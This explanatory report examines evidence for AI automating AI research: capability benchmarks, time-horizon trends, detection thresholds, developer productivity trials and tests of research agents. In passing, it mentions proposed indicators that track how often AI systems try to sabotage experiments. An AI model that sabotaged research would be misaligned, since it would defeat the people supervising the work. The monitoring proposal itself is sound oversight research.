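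Clark bases his case on many tests of the separate skills that AI research requires. In one of Anthropic's tests, AI systems rewrite a small training program to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI systems trailed human experts on a test of improving small language models after their initial training. The best AI systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for models that human experts had tuned.

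He was less sure that AI could produce original ideas. But he argued that it could automate AI research without radical creativity, only more slowly, because the research is mostly patient engineering. One of his reasons for doubt has since weakened. His best examples from mathematics in May were modest, but The New York Times reported that in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. However, choosing a research programme doesn't have a checkable answer as mathematics does.

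The forecast is still open, and its wording could make the result hard to judge. "Could plausibly" build a successor is a weaker condition than building one, and people may disagree about whether a human who approves the budget counts as involved. Even a clear result would be only modest evidence about Clark's judgement. It would favour him over a sceptic who gave 20% by three to one if the milestone arrived in time, and favour the sceptic by two to one if it did not.

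### Which signs have appeared

| Forecaster | Sign | Due | Standing in December 2026 | Expected under ordinary rapid progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Automation of higher-level jobs | No date | Appeared | Yes |
| Vinge | Faster spread of ideas | No date | Too vague to score | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes a Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due, and vague | Depends on the unit |
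| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Late, since passed | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | $2.5 trillion valuation | End of 2026 | Slightly short | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Probably reached at one company | Less likely, but possible as a one-time gain |
| Clark | AI research without people | End of 2028 | Not yet due | Possible |

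Both hypotheses predict most of the signs that have clearly appeared. The main exception is the speed-up in research, which is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

### Indicators for automated research

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026 to fill this gap. Some would come from experiments and staff surveys, and others from company records. About half mainly concern whether people can still supervise the work, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The rest track how much research AI does and how fast AI improves.

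They stress that no single measure is enough, and it is easy to see why. Most have an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Reading that suggests AI is taking over research | Another cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed test score | Falls faster each year | More staff and more experiments |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Rises | Dearer chips, or larger training runs |
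| Number of human researchers | Falls while progress continues | Budget cuts, with older work still paying off |
| Use of computing power inside the company | Shifts towards running AI systems | AI generates more training data for people's projects |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Rise | Staff overestimate the help they get |

Combinations of indicators are harder to explain away. One example is a faster fall in the first indicator while the numbers of staff and experiments stay flat. But companies hold most of the necessary data, and Chan and colleagues expect some of it to be too sensitive to publish. They suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially and publish industry totals.

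An earlier list came from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. It appears in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which ranks four research skills from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Tests exist for the lower two, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the upper two. Full automation needs all four, so the most relevant data may not appear until shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to progress from each skill to the next.

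Tests of AI's skill are leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do a task before companies assign it to AI. Records of what AI does inside companies are more realistic but arrive later. Workshop participants considered only three indicators both especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the measured pace of research progress, and researchers' impressions.

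Partial checks of these signs have had mixed results so far. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The price of computing power might also have been rising, as it would if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but Todd thought the gain was probably too small to speed up progress much.

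### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues mainly warn that better data may not change the minds of experts with strong views. At the workshop, most of these experts expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levels off below human ability in some important areas, and both groups could explain away contrary evidence.

For example, AI systems at the time were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion thought this showed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected one blamed the surrounding software and thought the problem would soon disappear. AI was also taking over a growing share of research tasks. Those who expected an explosion thought this would speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Skeptics thought AI was taking over the easy tasks, which had clear instructions and checkable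 results, so rapid progress on them would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

Forecasters describe four ways automation could develop, and all four would look alike for the first few years, with AI taking over more of the tasks that researchers do today. In an explosion, each gain speeds up the next until people have almost no role. In a fizzle, AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going. In the third, a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that progress needs and AI cannot yet do.

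There may be no single event to watch for either. "AI 2027" treats each new system as a milestone, reached when the company finishes training it. Within a year, the AI Futures Project conceded that "finishes training" had become a misnomer, because companies frequently update and partly retrain the same models. AI also takes over research piece by piece, and at different times in different companies. An announcement that AI has built its successor might come long after the important change, or describe a system that contributes little to overall progress.

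### Fixing the threshold first

A threshold chosen beforehand helps because people cannot redefine the sign after they see the result. The economist William Nordhaus set thresholds for national statistics, and Anthropic has set one for its own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's research work is a plausible cause.

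In a public report in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Without that number, the claim would have been almost impossible to dispute. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

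The measurement was still uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

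Doubling the old pace is not a special threshold in the feedback models either, because a one-time gain could also double the pace for a while. But a pace that stays doubled doesn't prove that the feedback has stopped. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would therefore need to include measurements of the pace of progress over several periods, along with the growth in chips and staff. For instance, forecasters could agree now that progress at twice the old rate in 2026 and three times the old rate in 2027, without faster growth in chips and staff, would count as evidence for acceleration, and that a return to 1.2 times would count as evidence against it.

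Forecasters rarely name the evidence that would prove them wrong. An exception is *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

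## Measurements of AI capability and how soon acceleration could be detected

Any threshold for the pace of AI progress depends on how people measure progress. The two most important public measures are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both have risen faster since about 2024 than before. The start of a self-sustaining acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a new training method combined with more computing power.

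### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's 50% time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of their successful completion times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

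The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve. The essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives two points for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These imply a b of about 0.83, so GPT-5 should finish about two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

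The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Individual tasks at the horizon can also have success rates far from 50%. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The last row of the table comes from METR's November update, whose results *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays from the news site The Information.

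| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2023 than over the whole period. It is less clear that the doubling time is still shrinking, because the newest figure falls between the previous two. The rows also overlap, and the 89-day figure is based on few models.

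By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The record a year earlier was about five hours, so the length of task AI could finish had doubled roughly three times, or about once every four months. In January, Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Progress therefore far exceeded an informed forecast, though a steady doubling time is enough to explain it.

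### When the tests run out

A test can't distinguish between models that can do nearly all of it. METR warned on its page from May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The problem had started earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress, enough to hide either a sudden acceleration or a complete stall.

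More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but according to its full title, measurement is becoming more difficult.

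Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend in AI time horizons less than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reran the calculation allowing for errors in these estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, which is about four months of progress at the latest pace. The trend could also change if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

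A new set of tasks can also change the measured doubling time by about a fifth. METR's January revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The two trends are based on overlapping but not identical sets of models, because METR tested fewer models on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

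### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining many. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a companion index of mathematics tests, the chance of a correct answer is

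p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

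The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these anchors are arbitrary, GPT-5's 20-point lead does not mean it is 15% better.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on this index, METR's horizon (on a logarithmic scale), the mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each series, from a straight line to a curve with a mathematical singularity. Each curve was fitted only to the earlier data, then checked on how well it predicted the next six months.

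Three of the four series showed acceleration. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models had. The fourth series, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

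A self-sustaining acceleration should keep bending the curve, whereas two straight lines describe only a change of speed. The data don't rule out such an acceleration, though, since several of the steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well. Kwa and colleagues had found that an exponential fitted the horizon much better than a curve with a singularity, but their data stopped in March 2025, when few reasoning models existed. Even a confirmed bend wouldn't establish that a singularity is coming, because Ord shows that growth can be super-exponential without ever reaching infinity.

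In November 2026, METR found evidence of a further speed-up at Anthropic, whose own version of the ECI had risen about twice as fast over the past year as before. Cotra gives the comparison period as the previous twelve months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Reasoning models were already spreading during most of either period, so the switch to them cannot easily explain a second doubling. But Google DeepMind's internal index has risen at a steady rate, so the second speed-up may not be industry-wide.

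### How much of the rise is computing power

Growing budgets would produce a steady exponential trend. The essay *Thoughts by a non-economist* points out that several inputs, including computing power, staff, data and investment, have also grown exponentially over time, which METR's graph doesn't show because it plots progress only against time. If those inputs stopped growing, the trend might stop too.

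Tadepalli attributes 54% of the horizon's growth to computing power and 46% to software. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, this split implies that software alone would double it about every 285 days and computing power alone about every 243. The software gains also depended on growing teams with growing experiment budgets.

Reasoning models complicate the split because they use more computing power for each answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the recent gain comes from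 letting models think for longer and training them to use the time well.

Gains from training reasoning models can arrive quickly and then slow. Companies trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Spending on this training began as a small part of the budget, so companies could increase it much faster than the total. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Such a burst of progress would make measured capability rise faster for a year or two, even if AI systems did none of the research.

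How much of the newer speed-up at Anthropic came from software depends on whether computing power also grew faster. If it did not, software must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable AI has supplied more research labour than he expected. A doubled pace of progress also rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always thought more plausible. The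 doubled pace also does not show how many of the new methods would have worked without ever-larger training runs.

### Famous problems solved

In the last months of 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Anthropic separately posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

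An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The disproof shows that "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist, which can be matched to the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

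These results are strong evidence against the views that AI can only recombine known solutions or can handle only work that people finish in hours, because generations of specialists had failed to find the three answers. The problems also fall outside METR's scale, which needs a human completion time for each task, because nobody had ever solved them.

AI solutions to previously unsolved problems are much weaker evidence of acceleration than of capability. Unsolved problems are concentrated just above the difficulty that the best human minds can handle, so an AI whose ability rose at a constant rate might solve almost none for years and then many within weeks. A burst of solutions therefore shows that AI has passed that level of ability, but not whether it is improving faster.

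Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because one can recognise a correct proof without knowing how to find it. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Proofs still need checking, however. Li and colleagues describe the 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that OpenAI released on 6 October. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

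Some AI research is similarly easy to check. Researchers can time a training program and learn within minutes whether a change made it run faster. Decisions about which line of research to pursue are harder to check, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

### Work without an answer key

METR tested some of this harder work in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on whether AI could run a laboratory. But it covers one kind of task at one time and doesn't show how quickly AI judgement is improving.

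The gap may also be large for everyday engineering. METR gives its testers and AI agents self-contained instructions and scores most results automatically, whereas a company's staff depend on earlier conversations and partly documented code. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents performed much worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

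If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, work inside companies would trail the tests by about a year and a half but improve at the same rate. The essay *Thoughts by a non-economist* calls this a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may lower the level of the trend without changing its slope. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections, which would mean that the gap is widening. Four months of data is little to go on, and the projections are not direct measurements of the same models on METR's tasks. The slope matters more than the level because a fixed gap only delays automation, while a growing one would mean that progress on tests is becoming less connected to progress in research.

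### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. Suppose the best AI system's time horizon doubles each period, and its success curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

| Period | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the start | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 76% |
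| 3 | 8 | 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 91% |

The three columns show the same systems. Their progress is accelerating when measured in hours, constant when measured in doublings, and slowing when measured on the test of one-hour tasks.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is known to have a consistent unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that an hour of time horizon, a doubling of that horizon or an ECI point always represents the same amount of improvement. The measures can rank models fairly well, but they can't show whether one advance was twice as big as another. Any claim that AI is improving exponentially or has stalled depends on being able to compare advances in this way.

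The time horizon has a known distortion of this kind. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

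METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for the early GPT-4 versions, and models crossed most of the easy part of the range in 2024 and early 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up in that period may therefore have needed little improvement in ability. The rise from about an hour in February 2025 to five hours that November was through a harder part of the range, so a graph of difficulty would show some of the acceleration in 2025 instead of 2024.

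An AI's time horizon could become infinite while its ability stayed modest. People split long projects into pieces, and an AI that could reliably plan, hand over and check such pieces might manage a project of any length, although it would be only slightly better than a model that failed after a month.

Measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance avoids part of the problem, because halving the number of operations means the same thing at any level. The estimates still depend on which level the analyst chooses. The safest evidence of acceleration is a bend in the trend that appears on several scales chosen before the data arrive. The 2024 bend meets the first condition, since it appears in three of Epoch AI's four series, although programming and mathematics dominate all three.

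### How long an ideal observer would need

Li and colleagues calculated how soon a perfect observer, free of all these measurement problems, could distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from steady exponential progress. In their model, AI software improves through separate discoveries that arrive at random times. The average rate of discovery stays constant under steady progress, but under acceleration each discovery raises it slightly, because better software does more research. The observer sees every discovery the moment it takes effect and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of discoveries, the observer must decide which case holds, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

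The number of discoveries needed is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error, and ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the discovery rate after each discovery. The power of two-thirds arises because the difference between the two cases builds up. The first few discoveries reveal almost nothing, but by the twentieth, the rates have moved well apart and each new gap between discoveries is more informative.

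Take discoveries that each improve the software by 10%, and let the discovery rate rise with software quality to the power 0.39, the value implied by the estimates of Chan and colleagues. Then:

- ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372, so each discovery raises the rate by 3.8%.
- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 3.19, and 0.0372^(−2/3) = 8.98.
- n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, or 29 discoveries.

The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 30 discoveries. The chance of error is 5.4% with 29 discoveries and 4.5% with 30. At the model's starting pace, 30 discoveries take an average of 11.4 months under acceleration, compared with about 18.6 months under steady progress. The model reaches its singularity after an average of 17.0 months, about 5.6 months after the thirtieth discovery.

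By then, the software is 17 times as good and progress is three times as fast as at the start. The pace doubles after about 19 discoveries, but that would not be enough, because the approximate formula implies that an observer who decided at that point would be wrong nearly one time in five.

The size of the discoveries makes a large difference, as the results of Li and colleagues show:

| Improvement per discovery | Approximate number needed | Exact number | Average time to decision (months) | Average time left (months) |
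|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 8 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 3 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Many small discoveries give the observer a nearly continuous record, while a few large ones leave too few gaps to compare. The formula also becomes less accurate as the discoveries get larger. The numbers of discoveries do not depend on the assumed starting pace, but the months do, so the months are only illustrations.

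Detection would be much harder for real observers. They have to estimate the normal rate from the same data, which Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, would require about 1.6 times as many discoveries. In the 10% case, that means about 46 discoveries and 14 months, with only three months left. Real observers also don't know the strength of the feedback in advance, and if it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough. In the model, acceleration starts on the first day, but a real acceleration might start at an unknown time partway through the record. Someone who repeats the test after every discovery will also eventually raise a false alarm by chance, unless the test accounts for the repetition.

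Above all, outsiders see only new models, each of which combines many discoveries that the company may have made months earlier. METR's January trend rested on only 11 record-setting models. If each visible step doubled the quality of the software, even the ideal observer would need nine steps and would decide with less than two months to spare. A company that logged every 1% gain could decide in less than seven months, with ten months to spare. It would also have information that these calculations leave out, such as how much of each gain came from AI and how much from extra chips.

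## Experiments on how much AI speeds up skilled work

Figures on how much people use AI, or how much code they write with it, don't measure how much faster the work gets done, because that depends on how long the same work would have taken without AI. To estimate that time, Epoch AI asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. The result could mislead if the models' estimates are wrong, or if engineers now use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

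In a randomised trial, chance decides whether people do each task with or without AI, so the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard. A large difference in completion time therefore probably comes from the AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which was run at METR. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

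Each developer listed real tasks, typically about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task, allowing AI on 136 tasks and forbidding it on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, and METR recorded their screens.

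The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The table shows how long a task that takes two hours without AI would take with it, based on each forecast and on the actual result.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
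| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was about the effect of AI, not about estimating time in general. The recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. With AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so anyone counting lines would have concluded that AI had made them much more productive.

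Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. AI might have sped up the same people on a small new project. The tools are also nearly two years old, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured matters more, because many current estimates of AI's effect on research still rely on what researchers believe.

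### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first trial. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
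| Second trial, 47 new developers | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish that AI saved any time. METR thinks AI probably did save time and that the trial understates how much, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

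Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The total saving would be about 30%. If the developer keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant says they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

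AI agents also make it hard to tell how long a task took, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs. METR has considered several new study designs, but all have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the work would be less realistic. Making some developers work entirely without AI would put off even more of the people who benefit from it.

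Surveys are easier to run than trials. In one that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

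### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a perfect trial of coding would not measure the speed of research, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of its original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
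|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only 50% of the work, better coding tools soon stop making much difference. Widening the range of tasks that AI can do matters far more.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. When code takes less time to write, researchers can try ideas that used to take too long to program. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

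Research also needs computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that 1% more computing power for experiments adds about 0.67% to a laboratory's effective research effort. In their simplest model, 1% more labour adds about 0.33%. If a tenfold gain in coding makes researchers 1.8 times as productive, research effort would then rise by only about 22% without extra chips (1.8 to the power of one-third).

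A single trial can't show a self-sustaining loop, in which AI's contribution would keep growing from one generation to the next. Researchers could look for this growth by repeating the same trial with each new generation of AI, using similar people and tasks. METR's two trials come closest, but their participants and tasks differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the shift from +19% to −18% came from better AI.

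### Handing over a whole research question

Some research has no obvious score to improve, and an agent has to decide what to test and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

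One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for AI use, a separate budget for experiments, and full web access.

The first paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the second 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents started with good ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts and recommended rejection in most rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

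The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing set-ups, and people stepped in only for a software bug and other logistics. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The original authors had also spent months on their questions and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected their choices. But they published the reviews, and a second run on the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

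The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. They planned runs with Fable 5 and Opus 5, but no results from these or later models seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the finding applies to the agents of mid-2026. METR's November result that AI-designed tests were not useful suggests that the weakness remained.

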